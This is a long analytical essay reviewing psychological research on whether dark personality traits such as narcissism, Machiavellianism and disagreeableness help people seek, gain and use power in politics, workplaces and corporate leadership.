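As a senator, Johnson convinced Herman Talmadge, a segregationist colleague from Georgia, that he too thought of the races as master and servant. As president, he gave a speech making a civil rights bill his first priority, and Talmadge told Caro that listening to it had made him feel sick. When Democracy Now! asked Caro what had changed Johnson, Caro replied that perhaps nothing had, and that Johnson may have hidden his real belief for 20 years.

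If Caro is right, power revealed something good in Johnson. He had shown his ruthlessness long before, by stealing an election on his way up and, as a student, blackmailing a girl into leaving a school race. But a president answers to different voters from a Texas senator, so Johnson may have acted partly from calculation. As a young man, before he had power, he taught the children of poor Mexican American families in Cotulla, Texas, and how he treated them is better evidence of his convictions than anything he told Talmadge.

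### Telling a change from a revelation

Caro's claim risks becoming empty, because a biographer can say of anything a leader does in office that he always had it in him. In a sense this is true even of someone whom power corrupts, since he must have been corruptible. The claim is testable only if "reveals" means that particular traits or wishes were there beforehand and that someone could have detected them, for example in how the leader treated children, servants or junior staff who were already at his mercy.

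Suppose researchers knew how 200 new mayors had treated such people years earlier. If power reveals character, the mayors who abuse their office should mostly be those who were already bullies, while the considerate ones stay considerate or become more generous, so the gap between the two groups would widen. If power changes people, many mayors with good records should also get worse, and early records should predict less well who abuses the office.

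Giving the mayors a personality test before and after the election would provide only limited evidence of whether power changed them. A mayor with a safe majority could score higher on dark traits than he did as a candidate just because he had stopped faking his answers. Ratings from people who were close to him before he had any political ambitions would be a better baseline.

The timing of a change in behavior also doesn't show whether power caused it. Owen claims that leaders change after several years, which could mean that power slowly corrupts them. But leaders often need years to remove their rivals, and a cruel leader might hide his cruelty until then. If he became considerate again after losing power, that would fit either view, since his character might have recovered or he might have started hiding his cruelty again. If he stayed arrogant after losing power, that would be somewhat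 better evidence that power had changed him, provided that people who knew him earlier had seen no arrogance. Selten says that anecdotes suggest the lack of self-criticism often persists.

Both views concern what happens after someone gains power, whereas selection concerns who gains it. If a lottery gave some people power and the winners then treated others worse than the losers did, selection could not explain the difference. Power might have either changed the winners or exposed traits they already had.

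Selection and the effect of office may also strengthen each other. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes research in which power increased the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism in the people who wanted power most. If that holds for politicians, the people most eager to run for office are also the ones it changes most for the worse, and experiments that give power to randomly chosen volunteers will underestimate its effect on people who sought it.

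## The view that dark traits bring no net advantage

Selfish and manipulative people may reach the top about as often as everyone else. On this view, they gain something by frightening people but lose about as much because fewer people want to help them. A manager who bullies a colleague into backing down wins that argument, but months later the colleague has little reason to warn him of a problem, recommend him for promotion or side with him against a rival.

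Researchers can test whether dark traits help people gain power by measuring personalities before careers begin and seeing who has power years later, which gives better evidence than examples of famous bullies. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this twice in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*. They measured disagreeableness, the low end of the Big Five trait agreeableness, rather than the dark triad itself. Disagreeable people tend to be quarrelsome, cold, selfish and deceitful.

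### Four routes to power

Anderson and his co-authors distinguish four ways of gaining power at work. Dominant-aggressive behaviour means intimidating and coercing people. Political behaviour means working out who matters and building alliances with them, which need not involve deceit. Communal behaviour, such as helping colleagues, earns goodwill and status. Competent behaviour means being good at what the group needs done.

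Disagreeable people should intimidate others more, which would help them rise. They might also do more politicking, if agreeable people avoid it as too selfish. But they should be less generous, which would hold them back. Earlier research gave no clear reason to expect them to be more or less competent. Disagreeable people could therefore gain more power than agreeable people, less, or the same amount, depending on how much each kind of behaviour matters. Anderson and his co-authors also considered the possibility that moderately disagreeable people do best, because very nasty people become isolated and others exploit very nice ones.

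### Students, fourteen years later

Between 1999 and 2008, researchers gave personality questionnaires to students at three American universities. In 2018, on average 14 years later, they contacted the former students again and analysed responses from 457 who worked in organisations with at least five people. These participants reported how much influence they had over decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in the hierarchy.

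Disagreeableness in college barely predicted power at work. Among equally outgoing people, those one standard deviation more disagreeable had on average .045 standard deviations more power (confidence interval −.04 to .14). The figure for extraversion was .25, so the method could detect an effect of personality. In a second sample of 214 people, the figures were .02 for disagreeableness (−.12 to .15) and .24 for extraversion. Weighting the two disagreeableness results by their precision gives about .04, with an interval from roughly −.04 to .11.

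Disagreeable people had no clear advantage even in the organisations whose cultures participants rated as the most harsh, mean, suspicious and selfish. The first sample provided slight evidence that disagreeableness helps in such workplaces, but the second provided almost none. The first sample also contained a faint hint that moderate disagreeableness was best, but the second did not. The result did not depend on gender, ethnicity, the size of the organisation or how often people changed jobs.

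Only 32.5% of the people the researchers reached for the first sample answered. For the second, they wrote to 3,187 addresses, many of them out of use, and stopped once they had enough replies. People who answered had similar personality scores to those who didn't, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias. If the disagreeable people who had risen furthest were too busy to reply, the study could have missed a real advantage even though the average scores matched. The error could also run the other way, because people whose careers have gone badly may not want to discuss them.

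Participants rated their own power, and arrogant people would presumably exaggerate theirs, which would make disagreeable people look more powerful than they are. The second sample reduces this concern because 540 coworkers also rated the participants' power. Their ratings agreed well with the participants' own, and the result held without the self-ratings. However, the participants supplied the coworkers' names, so an unpopular person could have picked the few colleagues who liked him.

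### How the gains and losses cancel

The coworkers and participants also rated the participants' behaviour. Reynolds (2020), in *Selfish and combative people don't actually get ahead at work*, quotes one of the items for dominant-aggressive behaviour: "I am willing to bully others to achieve important goals". All four kinds of behaviour were associated with having more power, but disagreeable people showed more of only one.

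| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness | Correlation with earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-aggressive | .21 | .22 | .14 |
| Political | .49 | −.09 | .37 |
| Communal | .36 | −.23 | .21 |
| Competent | .45 | −.11 | .28 |

The figures of −.09 and −.11 are too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The researchers then estimated that each additional standard deviation of disagreeableness added about .11 standard deviations of power through more intimidation and subtracted about .16 through less generosity. Because people reported their behaviour and power at the same time, some of the intimidation may have resulted from having power.

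These estimates also suggest how someone with dark traits could do better than average. Dividing the gain of .11 by the correlation of .22 between disagreeableness and intimidation gives about .5. So among equally generous people, one standard deviation more intimidation went with about half a standard deviation more power, over twice the difference implied by their simple correlation. Intimidation may therefore bring considerably more power to someone who keeps a reputation for kindness. Most disagreeable people evidently did not manage this, but a patient Machiavellian might, by bullying a few rivals and doing favours for everyone else.

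Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people did not gain less power than others, which suggests that organisations do not weed them out. Some theorists would expect them to gain less, because they hold that hierarchies exist to put the people who serve the group best in charge. The result supports neither Keltner's claim that considerate people rise nor the claim that bullies do.

### Fear and respect

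Evolutionary psychologists also distinguish dominance from prestige. People win rank by dominance when others fear them, and by prestige when others respect their skill or knowledge and freely defer to them. One person can have both, as when a teacher frightens some pupils into obedience while others listen because they admire her.

In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues had 36 groups of strangers work on a task and then rate one another. Dominance correlated at .68 with how influential group members thought someone was, and prestige at .57. Both correlated at only .17 with a behavioural measure of influence. Group members liked the prestigious people and had no particular liking for the dominant ones, who were influential anyway. This is the best evidence against the idea that bullies gain nothing, but strangers in a laboratory have no time to form a coalition against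 a bully or take revenge.

Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 project groups through a 16-week semester, with 30% of the course grade at stake. Early on, both dominance and prestige were associated with higher rank. After that, prestige raised people's later rank, while dominance had no clear effect. The difference between the two effects is uncertain because the interval for dominance (−.09 to .38) overlaps much of that for prestige (.05 to .66). Rank also raised later prestige, so someone who got ahead early by intimidation might end up respected because of their rank.

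Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to keep working in groups where bullying is normal, in wartime, and in formal hierarchies where a person's position allows him to punish others. The last exception is a large one, because a minister, a general or a chief executive can ruin a subordinate's career, while students in a project group can't fire each other. Intimidating others may therefore become more useful once someone has risen partway.

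### Demand for dominant leaders

Dark traits might bring an advantage in a crisis, even if they bring none in ordinary times. Ten Brinke expects people to want a more dominant leader in a crisis. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) argue in *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader* that economic uncertainty makes people feel they have lost control of their lives, and that they turn to a dominant leader to regain it.

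On the day of the third presidential debate in 2016, researchers asked 750 Americans whom they would vote for. Other participants had rated Donald Trump as more dominant and less prestigious than Hillary Clinton. People in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to choose Trump over Clinton, even after the researchers allowed for their politics. But they were also more likely to want neither candidate, which suggests that some were simply unhappy with Clinton. In a second survey, of 1,403 Americans, people in such areas wanted a more dominant local leader and cared less about having a respected one.

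Kakkar and Sivanathan also analysed answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries. Where unemployment had risen, people were more favourable to "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". The feeling of lost control accounted for only a few per cent of that link.

Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, point out that the original model explained only 0.2% of the variation in people's answers. They reanalysed part of the international data using people's own hardships instead of national unemployment. People who feared for their jobs or had gone without food were keener on a strong leader, but also on letting experts decide instead of the government. Hardship may therefore make people want somebody to take charge, whether or not that person is domineering, although government by experts is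 only a rough stand-in for prestige. The paper also objects to calling elected leaders dominant when voters support them freely and often admire them.

The evidence is stronger for war. In *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*, Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues (2025) asked 5,008 people in 25 countries to choose a leader between more and less dominant versions of the same face. According to PsyPost's *Major study points to evolved psychology behind support for strongmen*, 54% picked the more dominant face when they imagined their country at war, compared with 42% when they imagined it at peace.

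A real war seems to change what people want in a leader only a little. Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks into the Russian invasion of 2022. On a scale from 0 to 1, those asked about choosing a leader at that time rated competence at .89, warmth at .70 and dominance at .53. Thinking about the war instead of a future peace raised the dominance rating by about .03. A shift of that size could matter in a close election, but most voters would still prefer a competent and warm candidate to a dominant one.

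A leader can also be forceful without having a dark personality. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality*, a seminar abstract, is more directly relevant. It describes three small studies, with 58, 87 and 189 participants, in which people who felt unsure of who they were gave more support to leaders with psychopathic traits.

### Beyond ordinary careers

Anderson's participants averaged about 38 years old, and few of them can have reached the very top of anything large, where even a weak correlation can matter. If the upper limit in the first sample, .14, applied at every level of power, about 6% of the top one in 1,000 would score more than two standard deviations above the public's average on disagreeableness, compared with 2.3% of the public. At the lower limit of −.04, the share would be about 1.6%. The results rule out anything close to the correlation of .5 that a twenty-five-fold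 over-representation would require, at least for disagreeableness in careers like these. They are weaker evidence about extreme personalities, because a sample of 457 would normally include only about ten people more than two standard deviations above average.

Disagreeableness is also an imperfect stand-in for the dark triad. The researchers compared equally outgoing people, which removed an advantage that many narcissists have. Their result is therefore compatible with the small positive link that meta-analyses find between narcissism and becoming a leader. Disagreeableness leaves out the impulsiveness and possible boldness of psychopathy, so two people with the same disagreeableness score might have very different careers.

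Politics could also differ from office life in who decides whether a person rises. Cruelty loses him useful allies only if the people he mistreats, or those who hear about it, have some say in that decision. In an office they often do, because colleagues talk and managers ask around before promoting someone. A candidate for president can be charming to millions of voters who will never meet his staff. The leader of a coup needs loyal officers, but he can treat everyone else as badly as he likes. Anderson and his co-authors studied only American workplaces, and they leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power once they have it.

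## Do people high in these traits seek power more?

Wanting power is easier to study than the later steps toward gaining it, because researchers can ask members of the public whether they would like to hold office. Political scientists call this early interest "nascent ambition" and usually measure it by asking people whether they have ever thought about running and whether they feel qualified to.

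### Political ambition in the public

In 2017, Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers published an early study of dark traits and ambition among students. Those higher in narcissism or Machiavellianism were more likely to feel qualified for a political career and to expect to succeed in one. Peterson and Palmer (2019) also surveyed students, in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, and found that Machiavellians were more ambitious and liked the idea of campaigning. Narcissists had thought about running and felt qualified, but were less interested in the work of a campaign, so some may want office without ever campaigning for it.

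*The Dark is Rising* (Peterson and Palmer, 2021) reports the largest effects. It surveyed 804 paid online participants in the United States using the Dirty Dozen questionnaire. People at the very top of the combined dark-triad scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than those at the very bottom to have thought many times about running for office, and about 40 points more likely to feel qualified. All three traits were linked to both answers, although the link between narcissism and feeling qualified was borderline.

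These data can't show which trait matters most, because the three scales were measuring nearly the same thing. Scores on them correlated at .81 to .89, far more strongly than among Paulhus and Williams's students. Some participants may have agreed with whatever they read. Agreement with any Dirty Dozen statement counts as dark, and high scorers also reported more charitable activity, which is unexpected in callous people. The participants also completed a "Light Triad" questionnaire about faith in humanity, valuing other people and not using them as means to an end. It is meant to capture the opposite of the dark traits, yet dark and light scores were almost unrelated, as they would be if many people agreed with the statements on both questionnaires.

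In *Why Do They Run?*, Blais, Pruysers and Chen (2019) studied Canadians and found that narcissism, extraversion and low Honesty-Humility were the most important traits for ambition. Honesty-Humility, a trait in the six-factor HEXACO model, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and tends to be low in people with dark traits. Published studies link narcissism and Machiavellianism to ambition fairly consistently, but only some link psychopathy to it.

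The best evidence beyond North America comes from *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. People who scored lower on honesty-humility, one of the HEXACO personality traits, were more likely to have considered running, to feel at least somewhat qualified, and to report having been asked to run and having run. No other HEXACO trait was so consistently linked to all four outcomes. The study controlled for sex, age, education, income, interest in politics and other factors.

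| Outcome | Estimated chance at the lowest Honesty-Humility | Estimated chance at the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | 38% | 13% |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Has been asked to run | 14% | 6% |
| Has run for office | 21% | 2% |

Few people are at either extreme. People at the 75th percentile of Honesty-Humility were 6 percentage points less likely to have thought about running for office than people at the 25th, and 3 points less likely to have run. Interpolating between the extremes, someone two standard deviations below average would have roughly a 28% chance of having considered running, compared with 19% for an average person. That is about one and a half times the chance, as in the earlier example of four links. The same person would be more than twice as likely as an average person to have run.

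Still, the figures for having run probably exaggerate the link. About one in fifteen respondents (773) said they had run for office, which is a surprisingly large share. If some of them made it up, they were presumably among the less honest, and their answers would create a link between dishonesty and candidacy where none existed. The figures for feeling qualified have a similar problem, because an immodest person will feel qualified for most things.

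The result for being asked to run is harder to interpret. Party recruiters may like a certain ruthlessness or fail to notice it, or less modest people may put themselves where recruiters will find them. Van de Wardt and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They also found that agreeable people were somewhat more likely to have considered running and to have run. In the HEXACO model, agreeableness is largely about patience and not getting angry. The typical aspirant in these countries may therefore be a little greedy and insincere but fairly even-tempered, which sounds more like Machiavellianism than psychopathy.

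In an American study, people with more empathy were more interested in running for office and more likely to have run, which contradicts Taylor's claim that empathic people stay away from power. Perhaps politics attracts both people who want to help and people who want attention, while people who want neither don't run.

### Careers with influence

Political ambition is a narrow test, since most people who want power over others will look for it at work. Psychologists have therefore compared dark traits with the kinds of jobs people say they would like. An older paper, *Niche-specialization at work*, covered two samples of 424 and 274 people. It predicted that narcissists would prefer artistic, social and "enterprising" careers (the last includes managing and selling) and that psychopaths would prefer practical ones. The results generally matched these predictions.

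More recently, researchers from Singapore and the United States divided the dark triad into seven narrower traits, measured them in more than 600 American students, and asked about career interests two weeks later. According to Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident*, most of the seven were associated with some interest in influence, meaning leadership and persuasion in business, politics and law. Narcissists were drawn to influence and to creative work. Among Machiavellians, students with a cynical view of human nature were interested in leading, while those who scored high on manipulative tactics leaned towards creative work and jobs outdoors or with animals. The parts of psychopathy were also linked to other fields: boldness to health sciences such as medicine and nursing, meanness to technology and mechanical work, and impulsiveness to art and practical trades. If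 this holds up, the callous part of the triad does little to make people want to lead.

A student's interests are only a rough guide to a career. In *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions* (2026), De Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues also looked at the jobs people held. They measured D, the proposed core of the dark traits, in six samples totalling 8,409 people in Germany, the United States and Denmark. The clearest finding was that people with high D scores tended to be less interested in social work such as teaching, nursing and therapy (correlations of −.21 to −.50) and in artistic work (−.12 to −.31).

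The evidence on enterprising jobs, the category most relevant to seeking power, is mixed. People with higher D were more interested in such jobs in the German data, but not generally in the American or Danish data. In Scientific Frontline's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026), de Hesselle suggests that culture affects the link. The absence of a link in America is evidence against the idea that people with dark traits seek power everywhere. However, the enterprising category includes shop sales assistants as well as chief executives, and D combines narcissism with traits that may have no bearing on wanting to lead. If people with dark traits avoid caring professions, they must also be slightly over-represented in other work, even if power doesn't especially attract them.

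### What candidates report about themselves

Most people who consider running for office never do. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, surveyed people who had run in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022. Of the 3,842 candidates invited, 1,632 gave usable responses, more than a third of them from small parties outside parliament. Politicians tend to abandon long questionnaires about their faults, so the researchers used six statements, each rated from 1 to 5, such as "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" and "People who mess with me always regret it". The scale's reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer related items, was .67, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for comparing large groups but not for judging one candidate, and six items can't give separate scores for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

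The average score was 2.50, somewhat below the midpoint of 3. Maier and colleagues call this moderate, but they conclude that candidates are clearly darker than citizens because German students in another study scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower. The students answered different questionnaires, though, so the gap may only mean that these six statements are easier to agree with. For example, "I want my rivals to fail" is true of almost anyone running for election.

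Comparisons among the candidates are safer because they all answered the same questions. Younger, more right-wing and more ideologically extreme candidates scored higher. The differences were small, at about 0.3 points between a candidate aged 20 and one aged 80, and half a point between the far left and the far right. Together, the candidates' social and political characteristics explained only about 5% of the variation in their scores.

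Sitting members of parliament scored no higher than challengers, and candidates who won seats scored slightly lower than those who lost, by 0.13 points, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between winners and losers disappeared when the researchers also controlled for the HEXACO traits. That adjustment is hard to interpret because one of those traits, Honesty-Humility, is close to the opposite of what the six items measure, so controlling for it also removes much of the dark-trait variation. The researchers also began collecting answers the day after each election, when losers had more reason to feel resentful. Still, these results give no sign that candidates with higher dark-trait scores won more often. Separate research examines whether people high in narcissism are more likely to be chosen as leaders.

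Schumacher and Zettler (2019), in *House of Cards or West Wing?*, found by contrast that 239 candidates for the Danish parliament reported much higher Honesty-Humility than a sample of ordinary citizens. More experienced politicians reported more of it than newcomers, and right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. In Germany, however, candidates on the right scored higher on the dark traits.

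This is hard to reconcile with the five-country survey, in which Danes low in Honesty-Humility were more likely to say that they had run for office. Van de Wardt and his co-authors suggest that the people in their survey mostly ran for local office, and that parties or voters may reject dishonest candidates before they reach the national parliament. If so, dishonest people would be more common among those who want power but less common among those who get a lot of it. They also suggest that the Danish politicians may have rated themselves too favorably.

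### Would a manipulative candidate admit it?

The Danish candidates may have described themselves too favorably. They also rated themselves as more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience than the citizens rated themselves, and less emotional. Politicians may really be like that, but candidates trying to make a good impression would give the same answers.

Maier and his co-authors doubt that this badly distorted their German results. They argue that politicians may see some ruthlessness as part of the job and so may not mind admitting to it. They also argue that the candidates' high scores relative to citizens suggest honest answers, but this depends on the comparison with students being sound. They concede that their figures could be too low, since candidates of the two main parties on the right took part less often and candidates on the right scored higher. Sitting members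 also took part less often, and some candidates may have handed the questionnaire to their staff.

If candidates with dark traits hide them, surveys will underestimate those traits among candidates, and the truth could even be the opposite of the Danish finding. But researchers can't trust high scores while dismissing low ones as dishonest. Ratings by people who know the candidates well would help, as would observing what people do when they can gain by lying.

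### Catching dishonesty with dice

Economists have a simple way of doing the latter. A participant rolls a die in private, writes down the result and gets more money for higher numbers. The participant can lie about any single roll without being caught, but over many rolls an honest person is unlikely to score far above average. An honest person who rolls 42 times should total about 147, and fewer than one in a hundred would get above 173. If many totals are that high, a researcher can tell that a good number of people cheated but can't be certain which ones. The totals are an imperfect measure of cheating, because honest people sometimes roll high and some cheats inflate their results only a little. This tends to make any link between cheating and career plans look weaker than it is.

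Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang gave this task to university students in India for *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017). Students who seemed to cheat were more interested in government jobs. To check that the task was related to real conduct, Hanna and Wang also gave it to government nurses. Those who reported higher rolls were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

Danish students showed the opposite pattern. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues gave them a similar task for *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) and found that the more honest students wanted to work in the public sector. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred private firms, which paid better.

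A government job need not involve much power, and cheating at dice is not the same as having a dark personality. Two countries also differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which institutions matter. But the most likely explanation is that dishonest people choose jobs that reward dishonesty or ambition. An Indian official may have chances to collect bribes, whereas a Danish one has few and earns less than a banker. *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders* (de Vries, 2018) similarly argues that some situations are more attractive than others to dishonest, disagreeable and careless leaders.

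So the appeal of office to people with dark traits may vary between countries, and a country can change who applies by changing what the job offers. Higher pay, often proposed as a way to reduce corruption, might do harm in a country like Denmark, where Barfort and his co-authors concluded that it would attract more dishonest applicants to the public sector.

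## Does narcissism help people become leaders, and do they lead well?

Narcissists may do well when someone has to choose among candidates for a position, because they seem confident. Psychologists have mostly tested this by watching strangers pick a leader. To assess how narcissists perform once chosen, psychologists have used bosses' ratings and, for the highest offices, company results and historians' ratings of presidents.

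### Picking a leader among strangers

Researchers usually use a leaderless group discussion, in which a few strangers work on a problem with nobody in charge. Companies often assess managers similarly. *Leader Emergence* (Brunell, Gentry and colleagues, 2008) reports three such studies with groups of four.

In the first study, 432 students played officers of a student union choosing its next director. Each student argued for a different candidate, and the researchers had made the candidates equally qualified. When the students then rated one another, narcissism correlated at .16 with how much the rest of the group saw a student as its leader. It correlated more strongly with wanting to lead (.30) and with believing that one had led (.25). More narcissistic students were no better at getting their candidate chosen.

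In the second study, 408 other students imagined surviving a shipwreck and ranked 15 salvaged items by their importance for staying alive, first alone and then in groups. The researchers compared these rankings with those of an instructor at a Norwegian military survival school. Narcissistic students did no better than the rest, and groups with more narcissism in them did no better either. The narcissists again thought they had led (.30), but this time the others hardly agreed (.08).

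In the third study, 153 working managers, with an average of 11 years of managerial experience, played school board members deciding how to spend a large donation. Two observers with about 20 hours of training rated how much each manager led the discussion. Their ratings correlated at .20 with the managers' narcissism, so training did not stop the observers from being impressed by whatever impresses students. The two observers agreed closely with each other, but that may only be because the same things impressed them both.

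### The pooled results

In *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), Grijalva, Harms and colleagues combined these studies with many others in a meta-analysis. Because imperfect questionnaires and ratings make correlations look weaker than they are, they estimated what each correlation would be if the measures were perfectly reliable. This raised the average correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader from .12 to .16.

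| What researchers measured | Samples | People | Corrected correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a leader, all studies | 18 | 3,131 | .16 |
| Becoming a leader, acquainted for less than a week | 13 | 2,283 | .18 |
| Becoming a leader, acquainted for a week or more | 5 | 848 | .09 |
| Leading well, all studies except those relying on leaders' own ratings | 32 | 5,593 | .03 |
| Leading well, rated by supervisors | 19 | 3,390 | .04 |
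| Leading well, rated by peers | 8 | 1,523 | .02 |
| Leading well, rated by subordinates | 10 | 1,697 | .12 |
| Leading well, rated by the leaders themselves | 11 | 1,941 | .29 |

Twelve of the 18 samples on becoming a leader were made up of undergraduates, among whom the correlation with narcissism was .17. Among working adults it was .12. The drop from .18 to .09 with longer acquaintance is uncertain, because the two intervals overlap and in only five samples had people known each other for a week or more. But the drop matters for the highest offices, which usually go to people whose colleagues have known them for years. If .09 is the better figure for those offices, about 4% of the top one in 1,000 would be more than two standard deviations above the public's average in narcissism. A correlation of .16 would make it 7%.

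### Narcissistic or just outgoing?

Extraversion can account for the entire correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader. Narcissism correlates at .55 with extraversion, which correlates at .33 with becoming a leader. If extraversion were the only reason for the link, narcissism would correlate with becoming a leader at .55 × .33, or about .18. The actual figure is .16. Among equally outgoing people, one standard deviation more narcissism goes with .03 standard deviations less leadership, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

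A group that favours outgoing people, for whatever reason, will still end up with more narcissistic leaders than if it chose at random. Grijalva and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from the part of narcissism that overlaps with extraversion, probably a liking for authority and for showing off. Holding extraversion constant removes that part and leaves mostly entitlement and contempt for others. These traits don't seem to win people any support, but they don't lose them much either, at least among people who have just met. That fits Anderson's finding that disagreeable people gained about as much power as equally outgoing agreeable ones.

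Brunell's studies suggest that extraversion may not explain quite everything. In both student samples, total narcissism scores no longer predicted the group's ratings after controlling for the Big Five, but a "power" component of narcissism still did. Among the managers, narcissism predicted the observers' ratings even after controlling for sociability. These studies measured everything in the same people, whereas Grijalva and her co-authors took the .33 figure from an earlier meta-analysis of other samples. However, one of the power items is "I have a natural talent for influencing people", and some people who agree with it may actually have that talent.

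Nobody knows yet which part of being outgoing helps people become leaders. If groups follow whoever talks most, a hiring panel could correct for that by giving every candidate the same questions and the same amount of time. Correcting for self-confidence would be much harder, because panels often want it.

### When the first impression wears off

Delroy Paulhus, who later helped to name the dark triad, had groups of four to six people meet weekly for seven 20-minute discussions. After the first meeting, the others described the narcissists as "confident, entertaining, and physically attractive". By the last, they were using words such as "hostile, arrogant, and cold", as Grijalva and colleagues recount from his 1998 article. The narcissists' behaviour may not have changed, since talking over everyone can seem decisive at first but rude after several meetings.

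Ong, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *The Leader Ship Is Sinking*, followed groups for 12 weeks. Among 112 people who started as strangers, the more narcissistic ones got better leadership ratings from their peers at first but not later. Among 152 people who already knew one another, the more narcissistic ones were rated no better at first and worse by the end.

A follow-up, *The Leader Ship was destined to sink*, suggests that narcissists can become leaders through either dominance or prestige but tend to have plenty of dominance and little prestige, which is probably why their standing declines. Redhead's student project groups showed a similar pattern.

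None of these groups gave their leaders any formal power, so members could stop following a narcissist as soon as they tired of him.

### How well narcissists lead

Grijalva and colleagues found almost no link between narcissism and how well people lead (.03). They had expected narcissists to be worse leaders, because narcissists are bad at keeping up good relationships. Narcissists did rate their own leadership highly (.29), so a researcher who relied on leaders' self-ratings would wrongly conclude that narcissism makes people better leaders.

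An average near zero can result from real positive and negative effects that cancel out. After allowing for chance, Grijalva and her co-authors estimated that the true correlation ranges from about −.15 in some settings to .20 in others. The correlation may also depend on the questionnaire. Samples using the Narcissistic Personality Inventory averaged −.09, while those using a scale from Hogan Assessment Systems, a company that sells personality tests, averaged .06. This difference could be due to chance, but Hogan supplied much of the data on effectiveness and employed one of the co-authors.

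Subordinates rated narcissistic bosses slightly higher than the bosses' own superiors did, which is odd because subordinates have to live with them. One reason may be that the meta-analysis counted ratings of charisma as ratings of effectiveness, and narcissists can be charismatic without getting good results. However, *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a correlation of .44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, which includes abusing subordinates. Some of that is probably a halo effect, in which an employee who hates his boss marks him down on everything, because the link was stronger when the same followers rated both the narcissism and the behaviour. Even so, a manager can plausibly bully his staff and still satisfy the director who rates him. Braun (2017) reviewed 45 studies in *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes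 in Organizations* and similarly noted that a narcissist who gets on badly with his followers might still win over outside investors.

### Is a moderate amount best?

Another possibility is that some narcissism helps a leader but a lot of it hurts. Grijalva and colleagues tested this in six American organisations, using supervisors' ratings of 1,713 people. On average, leaders with middling narcissism scores did best.

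Their explanation is that as narcissism increases from a low level, a leader acquires helpful attitudes before harmful ones. Many people, including those who are only slightly narcissistic, will agree with the questionnaire item "I have an interesting mind", and believing this may give a leader some useful confidence. Few will agree that "No one ever got ahead by being modest", and those who do may well treat their colleagues badly. In the three samples where the researchers could check this, the items that fewer people endorsed tended to go with worse ratings.

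The curve is very shallow, with an average strength of −.06, so it explains less than half of 1% of the differences in leaders' ratings. All six samples bent in the expected direction, but only two clearly, and in the largest, 798 people in a pharmaceutical company, the relationship was almost straight. Grijalva and her co-authors advise employers to prefer candidates with average narcissism scores, but the effect seems too small to support that advice. The result also provides little evidence about extreme narcissists, because a sample of 1,713 people would normally include only about 40 who score more than two standard deviations above average.

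### Narcissistic chief executives

Chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, so Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's all about me*, looked for signs of narcissism in public records. They recorded how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently he featured in press releases, and how often he said "I" or "me" in interviews. They also compared his pay with that of the company's second-highest-paid executive.

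A study of 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software firms between 1992 and 2004 found that the more narcissistic ones changed strategy more and bought more companies and larger ones. Their firms had bigger wins and bigger losses, and their results fluctuated more, but on average they performed no better or worse than other firms. A Penn State press release, *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), quotes the researchers as calling narcissism an ingredient that stimulates "distinctive, extreme managerial actions".

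Each of these indicators could reflect something other than narcissism. A communications department may choose the photograph, and a founder who owns a third of the shares can have a large pay gap and heavy press coverage without being vain. Success could also produce these signs, if boards reward a chief executive after a good year and journalists then ask him about himself. Several weak indicators that point the same way are better evidence than any one alone, but a powerful, modest founder might score highly on most of them.

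Grijalva and colleagues also raise the concern that researchers who devise their own indicators of both narcissism and performance may unintentionally favour the result they expect. They predicted that such studies would find a stronger link between narcissism and effectiveness than studies using questionnaires. The link averaged .00 across the six samples of this kind, so the pooled results show no sign of that bias.

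The indicators also only rank chief executives against one another. They can't show whether chief executives are more narcissistic than other people, because people in most other jobs have no photograph in an annual report. They also can't separate the traits that helped someone get the job from the effects of holding it, because a chief executive's pay gap and publicity may grow with time in the job.

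Narcissism can help explain why some chief executives are hard to correct. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, predicted that highly narcissistic chief executives would respond relatively little to objective measures of their performance but would become much bolder after praise in the media. Such a chief executive might make a large acquisition after a flattering magazine profile, even though profits were falling.

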